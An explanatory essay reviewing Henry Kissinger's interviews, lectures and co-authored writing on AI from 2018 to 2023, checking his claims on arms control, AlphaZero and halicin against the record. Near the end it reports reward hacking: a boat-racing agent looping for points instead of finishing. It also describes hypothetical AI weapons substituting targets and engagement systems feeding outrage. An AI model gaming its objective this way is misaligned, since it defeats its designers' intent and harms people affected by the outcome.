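# Henry Kissinger's interviews and talks on AI, 2018–2023

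## How Kissinger came to AI, and what he first said about it in 2018

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and historian who directed much of US foreign policy under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In the last five years of his life he also spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI), in press and television interviews and at universities, think tanks and public conferences. His usual partner was Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Kissinger acknowledged that he had no technical training. He came to AI as a historian who wanted to know how a new technology changes people's understanding of the world, and as a strategist who had spent decades considering how rival powers can live with weapons that could destroy them both.

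### The strategist and the machines

Kissinger left Nazi Germany with his family in 1938 and later wrote his doctorate on European diplomacy in the early nineteenth century. He became widely known through *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which grew out of a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. His biographer Niall Ferguson summarizes its reasoning in the foreword to *Genesis* (2024), Kissinger's last book, written with Mundie and Schmidt. Kissinger estimated that a full Soviet attack on the fifty largest American cities would kill 15 to 20 million people at once. The United States could still do equal damage in return, so both sides would lose an all-out war. This is the basis of deterrence, in which a state prevents an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return.

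In 1957 Kissinger doubted that cutting arsenals or sending inspectors would remove the danger. By 1972, as Nixon's national security adviser, he was negotiating limits himself. That year's agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles and restricted defences against those missiles. Arms control, in which rivals agree to limit weapons, depends on verification, the means of checking that the other side is keeping its word. In 1972 most of the checking was done by satellite, because missile silos are large and fixed and analysts could count them in photographs. In December 2021, Kissinger said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". From 2019 on, he argued that AI is neither large nor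 countable.

The AI that caught Kissinger's attention came from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data or experience instead of following rules written by hand. A program for the board game Go contains millions of adjustable numbers that together determine which move it prefers. In self-play, the program plays against itself many times, with no human games to copy, and after each batch of games the training procedure shifts the numbers to make moves that led to wins more likely. This can produce a very strong player. But its skill is spread across the numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason a human player would give for a move, so people can see the result but can't say how the program reached it. This opacity became Kissinger's main theme.

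Kissinger had thought about how machines affect statecraft long before he took up AI, though he liked to present himself as a late and accidental arrival. "I had no incentive to get into any technological discussions," he said in TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a joint interview with Schmidt in November 2021. But Ferguson describes a January 1968 paper in which Kissinger proposed computers as a remedy for officials overwhelmed by information. Ferguson adds that after a year in the White House, Kissinger tried to get such a machine for his own use, but the CIA refused. His 2014 book, *World Order*, has about twenty pages on cyber technology.

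### Google and the conference door

Kissinger's friendship with Schmidt began at a conference, where Kissinger asked him how to remove unfavourable results about himself from Google. Schmidt told this story to a Princeton audience and placed the meeting about fifteen years earlier, as Bonette (2024) reported in *Eric Schmidt '76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI*. Schmidt invited him to speak at the company, and Kissinger recalled in November 2019 that he opened the speech by saying, "I consider Google a threat to civilization as I understand it" (The Sociable, 2019, *'Google is a threat to civilization'*). The story has several other versions. Schmidt told Newsweek in 2021 that Kissinger said at their first meeting that Google was going to destroy the world. Fortune (2026) puts that meeting early in Schmidt's time as chief executive, which would be some years before the date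 of about 2009 implied by his Princeton account. Schmidt also said at Harvard in December 2025, according to Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, that Kissinger was in his eighties when they met, which would put the meeting before May 2013.

The remark was about search engines, not AI. Kissinger told TIME that he objected to one company supplying information and adjusting it to what the public wanted or found plausible. "So the truth became relative," he said. Schmidt had him meet the people who wrote the ranking algorithms, to show him that results were not chosen arbitrarily. Kissinger accepted that thought went into the choice, but he still feared a private organisation with that much power.

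Kissinger came to AI some years later, through a conference session he wanted to miss. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Schmidt, whom he "didn't know very well", stood in the door of the room and urged him to go back in and listen. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), his essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger told the story without Schmidt. He wrote that he was about to skip the session when the start of the presentation kept him in his seat. The speaker described a program that had taught itself Go and "would soon challenge international champions".

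Sources differ on the year of the lecture. TIME dated it to the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. In the 2021 Newsweek interview, Kissinger said "five years ago", which also implies 2016. But the essay opens with "Three years ago, at a conference on transatlantic issues", and three years before the summer of 2018 is 2015.

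The earlier date, 2015, fits much better than 2016. According to Bilderberg Meetings (2016), the group met in Dresden from 9 to 12 June that year, and its listed topics included "Technological innovation" and cyber security but not AI. The 2015 list, which The Washington Times (2015) printed and the German broadcaster DW also reported, did include artificial intelligence. Kissinger and Schmidt both attended that year's meeting in the Austrian Alps, according to Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time*. The strongest evidence for 2015 is the history of Go. AlphaGo, the program of Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. A speaker could have said in June 2015 that the program would soon challenge champions, but by June 2016 it had already done so.

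It is uncertain who gave the lecture, because Bilderberg's rules forbid participants from identifying speakers. Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* quotes a guess in The Guardian that two Google executives, one of them from DeepMind, would lead the session. Kissinger recalled the speaker describing a machine that started from the basic rules and improved by playing itself, but the AlphaGo of 2015 learned first from millions of positions in human games and then from self-play. DeepMind did not publish a version that started from the rules alone until October 2017. Kissinger probably mixed what he had heard in 2015 with what he had read by 2018.

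After the lecture, Schmidt brought together four or five people every three or four weeks, Kissinger told TIME, and at that stage the talk was "just argumentative". These meetings later led to the book that Kissinger and Schmidt wrote with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Kissinger hoped that small groups could do for AI what professors had done for nuclear weapons. When those weapons were new, he said, worried professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met most Saturday afternoons to ask what could be done about them, and "they came up with the arms-control idea". The comparison leaves out that the professors' idea turned into treaties only after two governments had decided that they wanted limits and had satellites to check them.

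### "How the Enlightenment Ends"

Kissinger's essay was online by 19 May 2018, in the week before his ninety-fifth birthday, and ran in The Atlantic's June issue. Kissinger writes that the printing press allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine. This opened the Enlightenment, by which he means the period from the seventeenth century on when reason replaced religious faith as the main way Europeans explained the world. He says that age began with philosophical insights, which a new technology then spread, but the order is now reversed and the present has produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy".

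Kissinger spends several paragraphs on the internet before turning to AI, and repeats his earlier criticism of Google almost word for word. He says search engines learn to predict each user's preferences and tailor results to them, and "Truth becomes relative." In his view, AI goes further than both this and automation. Automation finds better means to objectives that people have set, whereas AI "establishes its own objectives".

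That last claim is the weakest in the essay, and Kissinger undercuts it himself a page later, where he writes that a Go program knows only one purpose, to win. DeepMind's engineers chose that purpose. The program found its own way of achieving it, which is remarkable but still a matter of means.

He then sets out three worries. One is that AI will produce unintended results, more because it lacks the context to understand its makers' instructions than because it turns on them. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 to make friendly conversation and that soon produced racist and sexist messages. Kissinger attributes this to the machine's inability to define "friendly" and "reasonable". He does not mention that users had deliberately fed it abuse to corrupt it, so the case is an example of sabotage at least as much as of misunderstanding.

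Kissinger also worries that AI will change human thought and values even when it does what people want. He argues that Go players used to seek not only victory but also strategies that might apply elsewhere in life. A program that only wins changes the game's purpose. He asks whether people could ever learn AlphaGo's unprecedented moves. It turned out they could, since professionals studied the programs' games and adopted some of their openings, but his larger point does not depend on this. He also asks whether parents want children to learn values "through discourse with untethered algorithms", a question he raised four years before chatbots became a mass product.

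Kissinger's last worry, and the one he gives the most weight, is that AI may reach its goals but be unable to explain why its conclusions are right. He writes that every civilisation has had some way to explain the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. He asks what will become of human consciousness if machines surpass its power to explain, and societies can no longer interpret the world in terms that mean anything to them.

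People have always relied on some things they could not explain, without giving up on reason. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. Kissinger's argument therefore depends on scale. He expects algorithms to drive a growing share of all human activity, and he fears that people will treat a mathematical process as if it were thought and either imitate it or simply accept its results. The threat to reason is small if unexplained results stay rare or researchers can explain them afterwards, but his concern is reasonable if such results become the normal way of settling questions. The only evidence he offers in the essay on which is more likely is the speed at which game programs had improved.

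The philosopher Yuk Hui raised another difficulty in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), arguing that the technology Kissinger sees superseding Enlightenment philosophy is itself rooted in Enlightenment thought.

Kissinger's proposals were modest compared with the problems he described. He said developers should ask themselves his questions as they build, and the US government "should consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to help form a national vision. He wanted this effort above all to relate AI to humanistic traditions, and he complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition.

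Ferguson recalls that many people found it odd for a 95-year-old statesman to take a position on AI. Schmidt was wrong to say later that before Kissinger entered the field "none of us were talking about the impact" of AI on governance, society and identity, a remark the Nixon Foundation reported from his talk at the Nixon Library in March 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and in 2017 thousands of researchers signed the Asilomar principles on the technology's risks and benefits. Kissinger brought an audience in foreign policy that those efforts had hardly reached.

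### At lunch and at the White House

Kissinger made what seem to be his first published spoken remarks on AI on 17 July 2018, the day after Donald Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki. He was having lunch at a French restaurant in Manhattan with Edward Luce of the Financial Times, who spent most of two hours trying to get his opinion of Trump. AI takes up one short paragraph of Luce's *Lunch with the FT*. Luce found Kissinger "more circumspect" on AI than on world politics, and Kissinger conceded that he was still grappling with it. He told Luce that, with only a few years left, he could only raise the issues: "I don't pretend to have the answers."

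Luce reports that Kissinger singled out one danger, autonomous warfare, in which machines would have to make ethical decisions. This was a new concern, since the essay doesn't discuss autonomous weapons and mentions security only to complain that governments paid too much attention to it. At lunch Kissinger was already moving towards the subject he knew best, and towards the question of human control, meaning whether a person rather than a machine decides to use force. He did not propose a rule or say which weapons he had in mind.

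Luce called the essay "terrifying" and told his readers that it compared humanity to the Incas before smallpox and the Spanish arrived. Luce added the mention of smallpox. Kissinger, who feared bewilderment more than extermination, had only asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

In December 2018 Kissinger brought up the essay at a closed White House meeting on "Industries of the Future", which Ivanka Trump had helped to organise. The chief executives of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Qualcomm and Oracle attended the meeting, held in the Roosevelt Room. The account of Kissinger's part comes from one unnamed source in the Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger warns tech, political leaders at White House about unregulated AI*: "He shared his views on AI and referenced the paper he had written." Despite the headline, nothing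 in the quotation concerns regulation, and the essay asks for a presidential commission, not for rules. President Trump, who alone could have appointed one, came in towards the end and talked mostly about trade. It is not known whether Kissinger raised the idea with him.

Kissinger thus sounds much surer in the 2018 essay than in conversation. In print he calls AI "inherently unstable", announces the end of an age and closes on a warning that begins "This much is certain". In conversation he was an old man with a few years left, raising issues. The difference is partly due to the occasion, since Luce had come to talk about Trump and gave AI only a few lines. Kissinger is also less sure in the essay than its title suggests. He admits that he lacks technical competence, and he asks some thirty questions and answers hardly any of them. He was confident about the size of the change and the need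 to hurry, but he said little more in The Atlantic than he had over lunch about what anyone should do.

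## The talks of 2019: unexplained machines and the limits of arms control

In 2019 Kissinger began to argue that the method the United States and the Soviet Union had used to limit nuclear weapons would not work for AI. He set out the argument on 28 February at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), during a three-day celebration of its new Schwarzman College of Computing. Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, interviewed him on stage. The college's *Agenda* (2019) lists the session under the title of his 2018 essay, "How the Enlightenment Ends".

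He had presented a shorter version at Yale in April 2018, a month before that essay appeared and three months before his lunch with Luce, so the Yale remarks are his earliest known on AI. "AI is much more complicated than nuclear arms control," he said, according to APSIA's *Johnson Center conference addresses cyberwarfare and artificial intelligence*. He said that in the Cold War "we had good estimates of Russia's capabilities", but that not every country admits to using cyber weapons.

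### The problem of counting

At MIT, Friedman asked Kissinger whether his experience with nuclear weapons suggested a similar need to regulate AI. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration*, in the student newspaper The Tech, reports his answer. Kissinger called arms control a "theory of numbers", in which each side agreed to reduce how many weapons it held. Such a limit is useful only if each side can count the other's weapons, so both must be open about what they have. He thought it would be very hard to get "the transparency that was essential for arms control" with AI. Secrecy is also an advantage, because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". MIT Technology Review also quoted him as saying that "sharing will be much more difficult", a line repeated in Futurism's *Controlling AI Weapons May Be Impossible, Warns Former US Secretary of State*.

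Kissinger treated two separate difficulties as one here. The first is that inspection is hard in practice. Software has no visible size, anyone with a copy can make another, and an inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person or a program will choose its targets. The second is that governments have a reason to refuse inspection even if it works. A country loses little by revealing that it has a thousand missiles, since its rival can't stop them anyway, and the news helps to deter an attack. But if it reveals a tactic its AI has devised, or a flaw its AI has found in the rival's software, the rival can prepare a defence. The second difficulty is harder to answer because better inspection would not solve it.

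Kissinger made nuclear arms control sound tidier than it was. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides went on to fit missiles with several warheads each. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year supports his view better. It had no verification system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a large secret weapons programme.

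*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more hopeful. It accepts that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but argues that states could prohibit particular uses if they agreed on exactly what they were banning and could check on each other, and it suggests several ways they might do so. At MIT, Kissinger spoke as if governments would either control AI as a whole or not control it at all. Enforcing a ban on a single use would require much less inspection than counting every program, though a government with something to hide would still have the reason Kissinger gave for keeping inspectors out.

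Friedman also asked whether AI meant the "end of democracy" and mentioned the data that Iran and China collect on their own people. According to The Tech, Kissinger replied that AI makes it possible "to supervise your population" instantaneously. The Boston Herald's report, which Government Technology republished as *Kissinger Warns of AI Dangers at MIT Conference*, quotes him as saying "control your population" instead. The difference matters because a government can watch people without controlling them.

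An interviewer asked Kissinger much the same question in April at the George W. Bush Institute's Forum on Leadership. In the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope*, he calls himself "a newcomer" who has studied the field "quite a bit", and says AI is already "out of the box".

### Deterrence without a visible weapon

Kissinger spoke on 5 November in Washington, at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired. Nadia Schadlow, who had been a deputy national security adviser under Trump, interviewed him. He extended his argument at MIT, about why rivals would find it hard to agree on limits, to how they would deal with each other in a crisis.

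A weapon deters only if the other side knows about it. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reports Kissinger's view that a state can't simply "put on the table" an AI capability as it could a missile. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and Kissinger imagined an attack after which the "enemy may not know where the threat came from for a while". He also said you may be unable to calm a rival "even if you wanted to", because neither side can be sure what the other is thinking.

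Attacks of uncertain origin were already a familiar problem in cyberwarfare. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018. Eight months is far too slow for nuclear deterrence, but the attacker was still blamed, and Kissinger didn't explain what AI would add to the problem. His point about reassurance is more specific to AI. A government that can't predict its own system can't honestly promise what the system will do. He came close to saying this when he remarked that "your weapons in a way become your partner" and asked how people could modify them when conditions change.

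His one practical proposal was that planners should test algorithms "in war games and even in actual situations" to learn how far they can rely on them. This is sensible, but a war game covers only the situations its designers thought of, and Kissinger's complaint about AI was that it does unexpected things. Testing in an "actual situation" means learning whether an algorithm is reliable during a real crisis. He also likened the danger to the outbreak of the First World War, a comparison he repeated in 2021.

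He insisted that he was not "arguing against AI", which might even "save us". He had told college students, "You work on the applications, I work on the implications." He thought the largest implication was a change in human consciousness. Gizmodo quotes him as saying it would be "like the Enlightenment", while The Sociable has "exceeding that of the Enlightenment".

### AlphaZero and the chess that AlphaGo never played

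Friedman had ended the MIT conversation by asking what would count as success if Kissinger came back in ten years to grade the new college. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger who attended, published the reply. Kissinger wanted to see whether researchers had "got a better grip than now exists" on the conceptions that AI produces. He wanted ideas comparable to the arms-control concepts of fifty years earlier, which "were not always successful" but rested on a theory that people could explain. He also hoped that the institutions behind the research would have made progress on its implications, beyond solving whatever problem first interested them. He didn't say how to measure any of this, but researchers have made some progress on the conceptions AI produces, using his favourite example.

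That example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, but he kept calling it AlphaGo, the name of an earlier program that plays only Go. At MIT he marvelled that AlphaGo, "by playing with itself", could come up with a new "style of chess", and The Tech marked the word "chess" as a mistake. According to Gizmodo, he confused the two programs again in November.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Science, December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained how AlphaZero learns. The programmers supply the rules and a neural network whose adjustable numbers start at random values. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before it moves, the program searches ahead, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or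 that it has seldom tried. This search usually improves on the network's first guess. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to what the search preferred. The next games start from better guesses, and the search improves on those too.

AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours. After four, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The finished program won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier match of 100 games, in which AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

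These are remarkable results, but Kissinger exaggerated them. He said in November that earlier chess computers were "defenseless" against AlphaZero, yet Stockfish drew 84 per cent of its games against it. He also said that no human being "in all of history" had developed such a form of chess. But Silver and colleagues showed that AlphaZero rediscovered common human openings and played them often. Its play was more novel after the opening, when it would, for example, give up pieces for a long-term advantage.

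The program could play millions of games in nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating them. This detail supports Kissinger's arms-control argument better than the chess does, because an inspector could count the chips but could not tell from the count what a program had learned on them.

Confusing Go with chess also obscures a limit of the technology. AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

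Kissinger's other example at MIT was wrong. He had learned that some self-driving cars inch forward at a stoplight, and he asked, "Where do they learn that? That's not in their instructions." The Tech explained in the same article that either engineers program the cars to do this or the cars learn it from recordings of human drivers. Google's engineers had said years earlier that they made their car edge forward at four-way stops to show other drivers that it was about to go.

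### What grandmasters learned from the machine

Kissinger said of AlphaZero's chess, "We need to understand that process." Players had already begun to do so by the end of 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that commentators had used the program's analysis to discuss that year's world championship match, and that two experts had gone through thousands of its games for a book. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) later examined its network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* and found that it had developed many of the concepts human players use, although it had never seen a human game.

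Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They took positions in which the program had preferred one line of play to several others, and searched its internal numbers for candidate concepts, which were patterns that were consistently stronger along the preferred line. They kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could account for them just as well.

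Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

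In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king just enough for White to sacrifice its queen several moves later and come out ahead.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They tested only four players, who may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general. The experiment also provides little evidence about ideas that can't be taught, since the researchers had tried to filter those out beforehand. Even so, it is good evidence against the view, which Kissinger implied more often than he stated, that such play lies beyond human understanding. But the grandmasters learned from examples. The researchers' method doesn't produce a written account of a concept, and they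 admit that it isn't always clear what the positions illustrating a concept have in common. Part of AlphaZero's chess therefore remains unexplained, if an explanation has to be a reason that one person can give another. The work also required specialists with full access to the program and came more than six years after the Science paper, while an official who must decide whether to act on a military program's advice will have much less time.

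### The protest at MIT

While Kissinger spoke, a crowd outside protested against his invitation. The Tech's *Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration* (2019) cites an organiser's estimate of about 150 people at the peak. Lantow estimated around 100 in *Met by protesters, Kissinger speaks at MIT on AI*. A banner on the student centre read "Celebrating Complicity with a Billionaire and War Criminal". The billionaire was Stephen Schwarzman, the private-equity executive who had given $350 million for the college.

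Two weeks earlier, 18 students, graduates, staff and professors had asked MIT to cancel the celebration and apologise for inviting Kissinger. In their column for The Tech, *Celebrating war criminals at MIT’s ‘ethical’ College of Computing* (2019), they accused him of prolonging the Vietnam War, directing secret bombing in Cambodia and Laos, and leading the effort to topple Chile's elected government. They also said his backing had helped Indonesia invade East Timor in 1975, which led to more than 100,000 deaths. Several protesters objected especially to hearing about ethics from Kissinger, whom MIT had scheduled directly before a panel on ethics and AI. The provost, Martin Schmidt, answered that Kissinger's essay dealt with "topics directly relevant to the launch program".

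The protesters objected to Kissinger being honoured and did not dispute what he said about arms control. He had negotiated the kind of limits he was describing, and whether one government can count another's software doesn't depend on who raises the question. His record matters more where he asked the audience to trust his judgement. He and Nixon hid the bombing of Cambodia from most of Congress, which is a fair reason to doubt his guidance on how governments should handle secret capabilities, though not his account of why treaties need verification.

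### "The Metamorphosis"

The Atlantic published *The Metamorphosis* in August 2019, between the spring talks and the Washington conference. Kissinger wrote it with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who was by then dean of MIT's new college. The article spells out a step that Kissinger had left implicit on stage. If a government's advantage depends on its rivals' ignorance, it would give up that advantage in any negotiation that required it to disclose what it has. They also ask whether fear of unknown weapons will tempt states to strike first, and warn that the incentive to hide "could mean absolute insecurity". In November, Kissinger added two points that are not in the article, the attack of unknown origin and the rival who cannot be reassured.

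The article is more careful about AlphaZero than the talks were. It names the right program and mentions that chess experts were studying its moves. It says that the training took "less than 24 hours", which is true but follows the 2017 paper rather than the nine hours reported in Science. But five months after The Tech's correction, the article repeats the story that self-driving cars inch forward although "nothing in the rules of driving" requires it. Oddly, neither of Kissinger's co-authors, a former head of Google and a computer scientist, removed the story.

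His co-authors probably did correct a more important claim, Kissinger's 2018 statement that AI "establishes its own objectives". The 2019 article says that AI has no "independently developed intent or goals". It also offers remedies, which Kissinger hardly did on stage, such as auditing AI systems, requiring a person to be involved in reading X-rays and founding a field of AI ethics. Its only remedy for security is the ability to disconnect a system from its network. The three authors call it "out of order" to ascribe human qualities to AI, but in November Kissinger told the commission's audience that their weapons would become their partners.

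## The 2021 interviews and events around The Age of AI

*The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) developed the ideas of "The Metamorphosis" at book length. It went on sale on 2 November, after the three men had met every Sunday afternoon for a year. In their view, people have known the world through faith and reason, and AI adds a third way. A trained system can find patterns that people have missed and perhaps could never find, and it delivers results without reasons that people can follow. They expect such systems to spread through science, commerce, war and childhood, leaving human reason "both augmented and diminished". People will have to decide, task by task, whether to restrict AI, work with it or defer to it, and will need a new philosophy to guide them. As in the 2019 article, the three say that AI has no intentions of its own, though it may reach an assigned goal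 by means nobody intended.

Kissinger spoke less carefully earlier that year. According to Dawn (2021), he told the McCain Institute's Sedona Forum on 30 April that "machines can develop their own judgement" and that this would matter enormously in a war between high-tech powers. Before his ninety-eighth birthday in May, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that China and the United States might each in theory win an AI conflict, but should limit it "by some kind of understanding". The South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict* does not report what the understanding would cover.

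That summer he spoke online to Nobel laureates and young scientists at the Lindau meeting, and urged them to learn enough history to think about what their discoveries do to society. "We can't do without arms control," he said, according to Times Higher Education's *Henry Kissinger* (2021), though he admitted that AI had nothing equivalent to a limit on warheads. He had explained in 2019 why such limits would be hard to extend to AI.

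### Galileo and the missing philosophy

In November Kissinger told TIME that Galileo and the other pioneers of the Enlightenment had to test their thinking against a prevailing philosophy, which in their day rested on faith. No philosophy dominates now, he said, so "the technologists can run wild".

The complaint goes back to his 2018 essay, and *The Age of AI* repeats it in much the same words, adding that the age "needs its own Descartes, its own Kant". The Galileo example shows why a dominant philosophy is useful even to people who reject it, since they have to make their case against it. But the example is awkward because the dominant philosophy wrongly held that the earth stood still, and its defenders had the power to silence Galileo. The Inquisition forced him to recant in 1633 and kept him under house arrest until he died.

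Technologists in 2021 were also not quite as free as Kissinger suggested. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a critical review of the book, Rotenberg (2021) lists AI principles that the OECD and the G20 had adopted in 2019, and a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members endorsed in the month the book appeared. But these are rules of conduct, and Kissinger wanted a broader, shared account of what the technology means.

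In Mosaic magazine's *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald a New Era in Human History?* (2021), the philanthropist Roger Hertog asked the three authors whether people might find new faith in God once the age of reason was over, and Kissinger called this "probable". At the Council on Foreign Relations on 20 December, Schmidt wondered instead whether people would invent a religion for the machines.

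### "Correct. But you don't know why"

Kissinger told TIME that in the world of reason he grew up in, each piece of evidence supports the next, but with AI "you come up with a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." The best test of this claim is halicin, an antibiotic that he and Schmidt discussed at the Council. Schmidt said that MIT scientists wanted to go through 100 million compounds, and built one network to generate candidates and another to grade how much they differed from existing antibiotics. Kissinger interrupted, "But they didn't know why." He said the scientists knew that the drug worked but "could not construct it by themselves" without AI.

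Most of this is wrong. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacterium *E. coli* growing, using 2,335 molecules whose effect they had measured. They then used the network to rank the compounds in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and tested the most promising in the laboratory. Halicin was among them. Chemists had made it years earlier as a possible treatment for diabetes, and Quanta Magazine (2020) describes it as "hiding in plain sight". The scientists needed AI only to identify it as a possible antibiotic.

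Schmidt's figure of 100 million compounds comes from a separate search, in which Stokes and colleagues ran the network over more than 107 million molecules from the ZINC15 database. They tested 23 of them and found eight that killed bacteria, none of which was halicin.

The researchers also found out how halicin works. A bacterium maintains a difference in acidity across its membrane and uses it to make energy. The review *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains that halicin destroys this difference, which kills the cell. The researchers reported this finding in the same paper as the discovery, more than twenty months before *The Age of AI* said that people "could not articulate precisely why it worked". The Economist's *Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021) accepted the book's wider lesson, that the algorithm had spotted aspects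 of reality people had not contemplated.

Kissinger's claim about the network was better supported, because its score for halicin came without a chemical explanation. But this limitation is not permanent. In 2023 a team from the same laboratory published a method that identifies the part of a molecule responsible for a high score, and used it to find a new class of antibiotics.

The book weakens his case further by comparing halicin to penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered by accident in 1928. People used penicillin, like aspirin, before they could explain how it worked, so halicin hardly shows "a different evolution of thinking" from the Enlightenment's, as Kissinger told the Council. Schmidt's remark that halicin "appears to work really well" needs qualifying because, according to *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, rats eliminate it so fast that it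 is unsuitable for infections throughout the body, though it may suit infections of the gut.

A mathematical proof found by AI is a different case, because a proof consists of reasons. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced one in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably from input to input, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. PSI's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved that some variable in such a polynomial of degree d has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

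The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, explains that if it is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. The chance that the quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer could read the most influential variable, then the next, until the polynomial is nearly constant and the answer is clear.

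Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof, and that human experts have gone over it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an explanation for others.

Understanding doesn't always come so quickly. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. That proof also had a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. Kissinger's phrase fitted those results for the time being, but the proofs gave reasons that specialists could work through, which a network's score for a molecule does not.

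### Weapons that follow their instructions

When TIME asked Kissinger about geopolitics, he imagined a war in which AI weapons are better at carrying out a plan but may also be effective at "what they think their objective is". In his example, a commander wants to hit target A, but another target meets the weapon's criteria better. *The Age of AI* makes the general point about unintended means, but the example of a substituted target is more concrete and easier for a listener to grasp.

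There is good evidence for the mechanism. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. It maximised what the reward measured, which was not what the researchers wanted. Unlike a missile aimed at fixed coordinates, a weapon that searches for a type of vehicle has the same weakness, because its designers can supply only examples or a description of it, and something else may match them.

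At the Council, Kissinger said that even if people teach a computer to work for their objectives, it may interpret the best means slightly differently, and after five years "there may be a very big gap" between their purpose and the result. A small difference that grows by 1 per cent a month will be 82 per cent larger after five years, but something has to make it grow. The book explains that most AI systems do not go on learning after training, so one that passes its tests will not later develop new behaviour by itself. The gap Kissinger described therefore requires either a system that keeps learning or people who keep building on a system's results without comparing them with what they first wanted.

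Schmidt described an example of this later in the same event, although neither man connected the two. A social media company wants revenue, so it maximises the time people spend on its service. Outrage holds their attention best, so the system learns to supply it. "So that may not have been what we wanted, but it's what happened," Schmidt said. The company could see its revenue rise every quarter but had no similar figure for the harm.

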